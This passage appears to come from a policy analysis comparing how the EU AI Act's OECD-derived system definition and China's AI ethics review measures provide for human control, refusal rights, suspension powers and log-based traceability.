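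The OECD also influenced the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act defines such a system as pursuing "explicit or implicit objectives", the phrase the OECD adopted in 2023 to replace "human-defined objectives". The definition therefore covers a system that follows goals no human chose, and if that system is high-risk, its provider must make it possible for people to stop it.

In China, the ethics review measures kept the heading 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy") from the expert committee's Norms, but the provisions in the sentence below it were split up. Article 24 and the off switch for recommendations provide versions of the right to refuse AI services, but only for certain decisions or services. The broader right to opt out is advisory. The power to suspend is now a committee's power to suspend a project. "Always under human control" appears only in advisory texts.

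Who holds control has also changed. The Norms gave every right in Article 3(4) to 人类, humankind. The 2021 law gives rights to individuals, and the 2026 measures refer to users who can control a system and committees that can suspend a project. The review criteria omit the statement that humans are "ultimately responsible". Reviewers instead check whether they can use logs to trace what happened at each stage.
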